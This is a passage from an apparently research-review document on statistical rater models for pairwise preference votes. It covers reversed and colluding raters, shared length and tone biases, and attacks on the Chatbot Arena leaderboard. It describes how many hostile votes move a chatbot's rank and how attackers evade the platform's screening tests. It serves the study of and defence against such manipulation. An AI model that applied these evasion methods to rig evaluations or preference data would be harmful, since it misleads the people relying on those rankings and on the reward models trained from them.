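Another way to remove the reversed solution is to constrain the model so that no rater can be adversarial. *Hierarchical Bayesian Crowdsourcing with Item Difficulty* (Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter, 2024) does this for yes-or-no labels. Its model describes each rater by sensitivity, the chance of answering "yes" when the truth is yes, and specificity, the chance of answering "no" when the truth is no.

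A rater with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 60% says "yes" 40% of the time whatever the truth is, and is therefore a spammer. In general, the two percentages of a spammer add up to 100%, and a lower total means that the rater is adversarial. Han and colleagues keep the total above 100% by writing the log-odds of sensitivity as

a_sens = −a_spec + log(1 + exp(h))

where a_spec is the log-odds of specificity and h can be any number. The last term is always positive. If specificity is 60%, sensitivity has to exceed 40%. It is 57% when h = 0 and approaches 40% as h becomes very negative, so the model can still describe raters who are almost random.

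The constraint also helps with computation. Han and colleagues explore the posterior with a random sampling method, which they run four times in parallel. Without the constraint, the posterior would have two mirror-image peaks, and different runs could settle on different peaks, making their average meaningless. With the constraint, all the runs gave consistent results on both datasets, one of dental X-rays and one of sentence pairs.

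With this constraint, the model can't represent a rater who is worse than chance, so it wastes a reversing rater's answers instead of flipping them. The constraint also doesn't guarantee that the remaining solution is correct. If most raters are adversarial, the model will classify them as cooperative and get the labels backwards. Han and colleagues justify the constraint by arguing that below-chance raters are less realistic in typical crowdsourcing. That seems reasonable for ordinary paid work, but less so when someone has a stake in the result.

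For pairwise data, BBQ's limit on q has the same drawback as requiring positive β's in the judge-aware model of Xu, Tan and colleagues. A milder rule restricts only the average β. If the β's must average 1, as in the model of Yu and colleagues, the reversed solution is impossible because its β's would average −1, but a single rater can in principle still have a negative β.

### What theory guarantees against coordinated raters

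Raters who coordinate can agree on any false ranking and follow it perfectly, instead of reversing every answer. They may then not need a majority to distort the results.

Suppose the honest raters again choose the better item 80% of the time, while the colluders always follow a ranking unrelated to the true one. With the true ranking, Crowd-BT predicts the honest answers better than coin tosses would, by an average of 0.19 nats per answer. With the colluders' ranking and very large gaps between the scores, it predicts their answers perfectly and gains 0.69 nats per answer. Without a penalty on extreme scores, the colluders' ranking therefore fits better once they make up about 22% of the raters.

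The threshold depends on how close the items are. It is about 40% if the better item wins 94% of the time, but only 3% if the better item wins 60% of the time. Above the threshold, an algorithm that starts near the honest ranking may stay there, even though the likelihood no longer favours that ranking. This may partly explain why a single, perfectly consistent artificial judge did so much damage in the experiments by Yu and colleagues.

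Other algorithms have stronger guarantees. The algorithm in *Crowdsourcing with Arbitrary Adversaries* (Kleindessner and Awasthi, 2018) allows almost half of the raters to behave in any way, including colluding perfectly and having different error rates on different tasks. The remaining raters must make mistakes independently, each at a rate that doesn't vary by task. Under these conditions, the algorithm's estimates of the raters' error rates approach the true values as the amount of data grows.

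Detection reaches a natural limit when half of the raters collude. They can answer exactly as honest raters would if every true answer were reversed. The data would then look the same whichever half was honest, so no algorithm could tell which half is honest from the data alone.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016) go past this limit in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* by adding outside evidence. Only a fraction a of the raters has to be reliable, even if this is a small minority, and the others can behave arbitrarily. The evaluator personally rates a few items as well. The aim is to find nearly all the good items while letting in at most a fraction ε of bad ones. If g is the fraction of items that are good, the work required is roughly

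ratings per rater: 1 / (g · a³ · ε⁴)

ratings by the evaluator: 1 / (g · ε²)

where both formulas leave out constants and logarithmic factors. Neither amount grows with the number of items or raters, and the evaluator's share doesn't depend on how many raters are reliable.

The evaluator's own ratings are essential when reliable raters are in the minority. If only a quarter of the raters are reliable, the rest can form three groups of the same size, each as consistent as the reliable group but with different opinions. The evaluator can at best identify the four groups from the raters' answers alone, and needs their own ratings to tell which group is reliable.

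However, the guarantee requires far more ratings than a crowd normally provides. With g and a both at one half and ε at 10%, the formulas give 200 ratings by the evaluator and 160,000 by each rater. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the number of ratings per rater by eight. These are upper bounds on the data needed, so less may be enough in practice, but they give little assurance when there are only 40 answers per rater.

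Neither guarantee applies directly to pairwise comparison. The first concerns tasks that each have their own correct answer, and the second concerns ratings of single items. The first also assumes a constant error rate, but an honest Bradley-Terry rater makes more mistakes on close pairs.

### A majority that prefers longer answers

Raters can share a bias without coordinating or intending harm. When they do, the correct ranking may not be among the model's solutions. Suppose four chatbot answers have the true order A, B, C, D, with adjacent scores one step (1.386) apart. Nearly all raters judge quality but add a bonus for length, and there are enough of them to determine the consensus. The few unbiased raters judge quality alone. The table shows how Crowd-BT and BBQ, run without priors, rate the unbiased raters.

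| Long answers | Bonus for length | Consensus | η of the unbiased raters | q of the unbiased raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and D | 2 steps | B, A, D, C | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| B and D | 4 steps | B, D, A, C | 0.54 | 0.09 |
| C and D | 4 steps | C, D, A, B | 0.20 | 0 |

The biased raters have an η and a q of 1 in every row. An evaluator who removed everyone with an η below 0.85 would remove exactly the raters who judged correctly. In the last row, Crowd-BT treats the unbiased raters as adversaries and reverses their judgments, which adds support for the two worst answers. A model that treated all raters alike would do less damage, because the unbiased raters' judgments would still count toward the correct ranking.

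Reversing the consensus ranking doesn't help. In the first row, this gives C, D, A, B, which is further from the true ranking. Adding raters from the same population doesn't help either, because it only makes the biased consensus more precise.

Gold questions detect biased raters only if the bias favors the wrong answer. In the first row, A and C are both short answers, and biased and unbiased raters both choose A 94% of the time. On A against B, unbiased raters choose the better answer 80% of the time and biased raters only 20%. An evaluator who selects gold pairs on which nearly all raters agree will tend to leave out pairs like A against B.

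### Evidence that many raters share a bias

Experts can share a preference for length. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers compared documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The document meant to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons, so the lawyers may have recovered the intended order partly by preferring longer documents.

Yang and colleagues tested this by inviting some of the lawyers back. They kept each "excellent" document and had the model rewrite its weaker competitor, which had been shorter, to be longer by about the same amount. Twelve lawyers made 300 of these comparisons.

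| Comparison | Excellent document preferred before | After the weaker one became longer |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent against intermediate (180) | 74.4% | 42.8% |
| Excellent against good (120) | 64.2% | 45.0% |
| All (300) | 70.3% | 43.7% |

Yang and colleagues interpret the change with a simple model, in which a document gains as much from being longer as it loses from being shorter and nothing else changes. The original preference was 20.3 points above chance. Under this model, length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about two thirds. The estimate is imprecise because there were only 12 lawyers, and its 95% interval runs from about 44% to 94%.

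They do not call all of this bias, because a longer legal document may contain more useful analysis, and rewriting a document to reach a word count can change more than its length. But the result does show that the lawyers' collective preference depended heavily on something correlated with length. If 43.7% is close to the true rate, adding lawyers would only make the panel more certain that the weaker documents were better.

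The direction of the length gap mattered more than its size. In the original data, the lawyers preferred the better document 64.0% of the time when the gap was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest. An evaluator who checked only whether larger gaps produced stronger preferences would have missed the effect.

Confident language is another cue that affects many people in the same way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed language models to answer either assertively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked factual errors in the answers, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed some errors overall, and more in assertive answers. They also found more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, whereas the researchers found fewer.

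Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. In a related experiment by Hosking and colleagues, crowdworkers gave a lower rating more than 97% of the time to an answer that belonged to a different question. They were paying attention, but checking facts takes more effort than noticing tone.

Language-model judges respond to some of the same cues as human raters, including assertive wording (in tests by Tripathi and colleagues) and length (in *PRIMEAPE*). Adding a language model to a human panel therefore adds less independent evidence than it seems to, and a rater model may estimate that both are reliable because they agree on length or tone.

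A third shared tendency is to overlook isolated errors. Under the usual definition, a summary is faithful only if the source supports every sentence. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, examined summaries that people had labelled faithful although five language models had all flagged the same sentence as unsupported. They reviewed 78 of these sentences from four datasets and found that 61 were unsupported. People seem to accept a summary when most of it is right. These labels are for single summaries, but a similar habit in pairwise comparison would favour a polished answer with one serious mistake.

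Shared biases also limit tests of whether a language model can replace a human rater. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) replaces one of several human answers to each item with the model's answer. The model passes if agreement within the panel doesn't fall by more than a small margin. Agreement rose in 49 of the 71 cases in which a model passed with the default prompts. This could mean that the model is more accurate than a typical person, or that it follows the group's shared habits more consistently.

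Omar and colleagues acknowledge that a bias shared by people and the model is a limitation of every test based on human annotations. When they simulated such a bias, the test's rate of accepting models noisier than the human raters stayed below 5%. But if people and the model are equally biased, their agreement can't show that both are wrong. A better check used an image dataset with known labels, where the test accepted eight of the nine model setups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 less accurate ones. The raters there were 94% accurate on average, so a shared bias could do little harm.

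### Outside evidence that can settle the matter

Almost any gold questions with reliable answers can reveal an upside-down ranking, because the ranking and its reverse disagree about every pair. To detect a shared bias, the evaluator first has to suspect a particular cue, such as length. Gold questions can then test for it if the better item lacks the cue, as when a short correct answer is paired with a long wrong one. If raters who favor longer answers are common, many raters will fail these questions, including raters with a high η.

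Controlled edits, such as padding an answer with text that adds nothing, can reveal a shared bias even if the evaluator doesn't know which answer is better. If raters prefer the padded version 60% of the time, about 200 independent comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. However, it is hard to change only one property of an answer. The rewritten legal documents differed in more than length, and Hosking and colleagues found that cautious answers tended to be shorter and so contained fewer claims that could be wrong.

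After an edit shows that a bias exists, the evaluator still has to estimate how much the cue affects raters' choices in order to correct the ranking. Ordinary comparisons can't provide this estimate if all raters share the bias, but the padded pairs can. If raters choose the padded version 60% of the time, the extra length adds about 0.41 to the log-odds of being chosen, and the evaluator can subtract a corresponding amount when one answer is longer than the other. This assumes that length has a similar effect in ordinary pairs, where it may come with useful content.

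Expert panels help if the experts work differently from the crowd. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* had 3 to 35 years of experience, but they compared whole documents, as any rater would, and the median comparison took just under two minutes. In *Averaging Bias*, the reviewers found the missed errors by checking one sentence at a time against the source, so a good overall impression was much less useful as a shortcut. A small panel that checks individual claims may be better evidence against a shared bias than a larger panel of experts who answer the same question as the crowd.

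## Can rater models protect public leaderboards and preference data?

Rater models give public leaderboards only limited protection, because most visitors cast too few votes for anyone to estimate their reliability. The models are better suited to training data from paid raters, who may make thousands of comparisons each. In both settings, removing low-reliability raters also removes some honest people who disagree with the majority.

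### Why open voting is hard to screen

On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous chatbots and votes for the better one. According to Arena's *FAQ*, visitors can vote as often as they like, but the site counts only votes cast before it reveals the chatbots' names.

Most people vote very little. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, compared the platform's data with two other collections of human preferences:

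| Dataset | Conversations | People | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, January 2024 | 243,329 | 90,051 | 2.7 |
| OpenAssistant | 66,497 | 13,500 | 4.9 |
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 338,704 | 143 | 2,369 |

Telling a careful rater from a random one takes dozens of comparisons, so an average of 2.7 per rater is far too low. A banned rater can also return under a new account. Because visitors write their own prompts, two people rarely judge the same pair of answers. If they disagree about which chatbot is better, both may be right about the answers they saw.

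The typical vote is reasonably good. When Chiang and colleagues had experts fact-check a sample of answers, the experts agreed with the visitors' votes 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. A small group of voters with a reason to cheat is a bigger worry.

### How many votes does it take to move a chatbot?

Several groups have simulated attacks on copies of the platform's past votes. The attackers have to recognise the anonymous chatbot they want to promote and then vote for it.

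| Study | Votes in the data | Hostile votes | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, 2024 | 55,000 | 10% of votes | Three promoted chatbots each rose at least 4 places |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | 1.7 million | 3,127 | One chatbot rose from 5th to 1st |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | 1.7 million | 381 | One chatbot rose from 129th to 125th |
| Fleisig and colleagues, 2026 | 100,000 | Up to 10,000 extra | 23 of 55 chatbots could rise more than 10 places, and one rose 20 |

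*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) also tested careless voting. Replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved one chatbot up five places and another down five, while a third did not move. Some of this movement is probably due to chance, since the three chatbots together appeared in less than 10% of the comparisons. When only 1% of the votes were hostile, one of the chatbots those votes promoted fell two places.

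In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) estimated how many hostile votes it would take to change a chatbot's rank. Among the top five chatbots, six of the eight possible one-place moves took fewer than 1,000 votes. Moving a chatbot from fifth to first took 3,127 votes, equal to 0.2% of all votes but 6.6% of that chatbot's own votes. The attackers would also have needed about 206,000 interactions with the site, because it rarely shows any one chatbot.

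The newest study, *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), found that the number of votes needed to raise a model's rank grows roughly in proportion to the size of the leaderboard. Raising a model two or three places took less than 2% of the votes. On Arena's main text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, 2% would be about 100,000.

Close scores make manipulation easier. Fleisig and colleagues found that the easiest chatbots to promote were those just below a cluster of similar scores. Close scores can also make rankings fragile when the votes are honest. According to *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025), removing a few votes can reorder the top of a leaderboard, and rankings for vision, web design and search are similarly fragile.

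### Honest votes on chosen prompts

Leaderboards can be manipulated without dishonest votes. Fleisig and colleagues added copies of real votes from whichever language most favored a given chatbot. One chatbot rose from 33rd to 18th place when the added votes all came from Hungarian prompts. Because these votes copied genuine preferences, a rater model would have had no dishonest votes to detect.

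A rater model might still give these voters a low reliability, because their votes favour a chatbot that the overall ranking places low. But it would do the same to ordinary Hungarian speakers, who would vote the same way. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping prompts by language or topic and giving each group equal weight, which limits the influence of many similar prompts without estimating the voters' reliability.

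A company can also raise its chatbot's rank by entering copies of other chatbots that its own chatbot usually beats and its rivals often lose to. This moved chatbots up as many as 15 places. Giving more weight to wins by strong chatbots reduced the largest rise to 8 places but increased the average rise from 2.74 to 2.81.

### Tests for unusual voters

The platform's first published test asks how surprising each vote is. Suppose 5% of earlier voters preferred the second chatbot in a pair. A new vote for that chatbot then gets a p-value of about 0.05. After j votes, the test combines a voter's p-values into

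M = −2 · (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_j)

and flags the voter if M is above a cut-off. It checks at five random points within the first 100 votes, so that cheats can't plan around the checks.

Chiang and colleagues tested this on 25 users whose prompts were repetitive or meaningless and 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the abnormal users and one normal user. Most of the abnormal users it missed behaved abnormally only some of the time. The sample is small, and one false alarm in 25 would be a high rate for a large site. At these rates, if only 1% of users were abnormal, nearly nine in ten of those flagged would be normal.

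The formula is also poor at catching random clicking. A vote for the first chatbot in a pair always gets a p-value of 1, so it never looks suspicious. The cut-off also relies on honest p-values being spread evenly between 0 and 1, but those from two-way votes are not. Ignoring ties, a voter who always chose at random would eventually exceed the cut-off only if honest votes on the typical pair were split more unevenly than about 98 to 2. The 13 users it caught were presumably doing something more distinctive than clicking at random.

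Huang and colleagues propose comparing a voter's whole record with simulated honest records and flagging it if fewer than 1% of the simulated ones are as unusual. This catches attackers who vote at random when their target is absent. It fails against those who follow the public ranking then, like the single-target adversary described earlier.

One proposed defense is to publish a slightly altered ranking. A voter who copies it will also copy its deliberate errors, which honest voters have no reason to do. Altering the ranking more makes copying easier to detect but also makes the leaderboard less accurate.

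Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, tested three defences:

- Suspending users who kept repeating the same vote removed about 80% of the gain from one simple attack, but attackers can avoid it by varying their votes.
- A test like that of Huang and colleagues worked until the attackers mixed in some ordinary votes.
- Discarding votes that contradicted a strong favourite reduced the gains, but the best attacks still raised a chatbot by six or seven places under the strictest setting.

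The third defence also distorts honest results. In its strictest form, it drops every vote against a chatbot with more than a 70% chance of winning. If honest voters prefer one chatbot to another 75% of the time, the filter keeps only the votes for the favourite, which then wins 100% of the time in the new data.

Screening votes in groups could partly make up for having few votes from each person. Suppose a chatbot normally wins half its comparisons, and 10% of 1,000 votes from new accounts come from attackers who always vote for it. Its win rate among those 1,000 votes rises to about 55%, roughly three standard errors above normal, even if no account voted more than twice. But this doesn't show which accounts are hostile, and an influx of genuine fans would look the same.

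### am-ELO: a reliability parameter for arena voters

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a full rater model to Chatbot Arena votes. It gives each voter an "ability", which is the same as β in the Boltzmann-rational model, and fits it together with the chatbots' scores. Voters whose ability is negative or below a chosen cut-off get a warning or have their votes discarded.

The data came from 13,000 internet addresses, but only 42 voters cast at least the 50 votes that Liu and colleagues required. They cast 4,321 of the 33,000 votes, so the method did not use about 87% of the votes. On a real leaderboard, an attacker could avoid an ability estimate by casting fewer than 50 votes per account. Leaving out everyone below the minimum would stop this, but it would also exclude most honest voters.

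For the 42 voters, adding abilities reduced the squared error in predicting votes from 0.1234 to 0.1208, or about 2%. The gain was larger when Liu and colleagues altered the votes of up to half the voters. They reversed the votes, turned them all into ties, made "random" changes or used a mixture. Except in the all-ties case, which hardly affected any method, am-ELO cut the inconsistency in the ranking to 30% of its level without abilities. Its score for detecting the voters whose votes were altered, which accounts for both misses and false alarms, reached 90% with a cut-off of 0 and up to 95% with a cut-off of 0.005.

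However, the "random" voters were mostly reversing raters, who are much easier to catch than truly random ones. Each vote for a winner had a 50% chance of becoming a tie and a 50% chance of becoming a vote for the loser. A voter who had picked the better chatbot 80% of the time would afterwards pick the worse one four times as often as the better one. About half of truly random voters would have an ability above 0 by chance, so a cut-off of 0 would miss that half.

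Liu and colleagues also found the reversed solution. When they started the fit from five random points without constraining the abilities, two runs ended with one ranking and three with its reverse. Requiring the abilities to add up to 1 fixed this, but they acknowledge that the constraint assumes most voters are honest. They also acknowledge that ability mainly measures how well a voter discriminates between chatbots and agrees with other voters.

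### Making votes more expensive

Because statistical tests are fairly easy to evade, the more dependable defences make cheating cost more. Huang and colleagues describe the cost of an attack as

accounts × cost per account + actions × cost per action + preparation

Without defences, an attacker needs one account and pays almost nothing per interaction, so the main cost is about $440 for preparation. Moving the fifth-placed chatbot to first takes about 206,000 interactions. If each account were limited to 100, the attacker would need 2,060 accounts, and requiring a phone number or social media profile for each would make them harder to get. Rejecting repeated prompts would add an estimated $2.20 per interaction, or about $450,000 in total, but would do little against attackers who can recognise the chatbot from any answer.

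These measures work even if nobody can tell which votes are hostile, but they also deter honest visitors. Huang and colleagues note that people may use the site differently once they have to log in. Zhao and colleagues suggest asking voters to explain their choice, which would discourage careless voting but also require more effort from honest voters.

### How Arena screens votes in 2026

In January 2025, the platform told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. It already had bot detection and limits on voting, and it was adding logins and further bot checks.

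Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists the main changes since then. In July 2025, Arena strengthened two filters. One is for heavily repeated prompts and removes about 10% of votes. The other is for conversations in which the user tries to find out a chatbot's identity and affects less than 4%. In September 2025, Arena began removing votes from users with "statistically anomalous voting patterns". Since January 2026, it has applied its filters more consistently, with little effect on the rankings.

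The anomaly filter is the closest of these to a rater model. Arena gives no cut-off in the changelog and doesn't say how many voters the filter removes or how many of those are honest. Secrecy makes the filter harder to evade but also prevents outsiders from checking whether it removes people with unusual tastes.

In May 2026, Arena added two bias terms to the Bradley-Terry model for votes collected during ordinary chats. One corrects for a preference for the answer on the left, and the other for the advantage a chatbot has when a chatbot from the same company wrote the earlier part of the conversation. These terms apply to all voters together, so they need no minimum number of votes per person. Favoring the left answer is clearly a bias, but the same-company advantage may partly reflect a real preference, since a reply that fits the rest of the conversation can be more useful.

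### What bad comparisons do to a reward model

Companies also use pairwise votes to train *reward models*, which score answers to predict which ones people will prefer. According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEval on July 30, 2026. AutoEval uses Arena's own reward model to rank new chatbots before enough people have voted.

Arena trained the model on millions of votes and tested it on chatbots released after April 2026. The resulting scores had a rank correlation above 0.98 with scores based on live votes. This is good evidence that the model reproduces voters' preferences, but a comparison with live votes can't reveal a bias that most voters share.

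Reward models are usually trained on the assumption that people choose between two answers as the Bradley-Terry model describes. Random or reversed votes spread evenly over the data therefore shrink the gaps between the reward model's scores, as they do in a ranking, but don't change which answer scores higher as long as most raters are honest.

Bad votes are more dangerous when they are concentrated on one subject. A reward model takes the prompt as input, so it can learn different preferences for different subjects. Suppose hostile raters supply only 1% of all comparisons but 60% of those about a particular company. If they always choose B and honest raters choose A 80% of the time, A wins 32% of the comparisons about that company, and the reward model learns to prefer B there. An overall reliability parameter would barely change if these raters answered honestly on everything else.

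The β of the Boltzmann-rational model is easy to add to a reward model. Training multiplies the gap between two answers' scores by the rater's β and estimates each rater's β along with the reward model. The leaderboard studies above measure rankings, not reward models trained on the altered votes, so they can't show how much adding β would help.

There is at least much more data per rater. The 143 people in Anthropic's dataset averaged 2,369 conversations each. Divided evenly among 20 subjects, that is about 118 per subject, enough for a rough estimate of a rater's reliability in each. These estimates could expose a rater who cheated on only one subject and answered honestly on the others.

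### What happens to dissenting groups

Filtering raters by reliability can change which answer a reward model scores highest, even if every rater is honest. Suppose 60% of raters rank three answers A > B > C and the other 40% rank them B > C > A. All of them answer consistently and see every pair equally often.

| Answer | Comparisons won, all raters | Comparisons won, 40% removed |
|---|---|---|
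| A | 60% | 100% |
| B | 70% | 50% |
| C | 20% | 0% |

With all the raters included, the Bradley-Terry model ranks B first because nobody ranks it last. Fleisig and colleagues explain this with a result by Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, who showed that fitting the model to a mixed population amounts to a Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by how many others people rank below it.

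Crowd-BT would put A first. If it assumes that the larger group is honest, its best fit gives those raters an η of 1 and the others an η of one third, which is worse than random. If the evaluator then removes the apparently unreliable 40%, the remaining data show unanimous support for A, which the removed raters ranked last. A reward model trained on those data would not learn the compromise or that people disagreed.

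am-ELO's cut-off could remove milder dissenters too. With 42 voters whose abilities add up to 1, the average ability is 0.024. Suppose the better chatbot has an 80% chance of winning in every pair, and a dissenter who is as noisy as the other voters agrees with the consensus ranking on 60% of pairs. Their ability would be about 0.004, just below the cut-off of 0.005. Liu and colleagues also suggest rewarding voters in proportion to ability, which would encourage people to vote for whichever answer they expect others to prefer.

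Disagreement of this kind is common even among careful people. Zhao and colleagues gave four motivated students clear criteria and unlimited time to judge answers to open-ended questions. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, ranged from −0.12 to 0.27. Agreement this low would have given a filter little basis for distinguishing these students from careless voters. In the 2025 study of opinion ratings described earlier, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues found that real filters often mistook careful raters for careless ones.

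Zhao and colleagues argue that honest but divided votes are useful because they show that two chatbots are about equally good on many questions. They think voters may agree more in their overall rankings of the chatbots than in their individual votes. Those rankings would then be a fairer basis for screening voters, but only those who vote often enough to have a ranking. An evaluator who filters votes can check what share the filter removes in each language and subject. If it removes 3% of votes overall but 30% of those in Hungarian, the removed Hungarian votes may come from a coordinated campaign, but they may equally come from Hungarian speakers whose preferences differ from other voters'.
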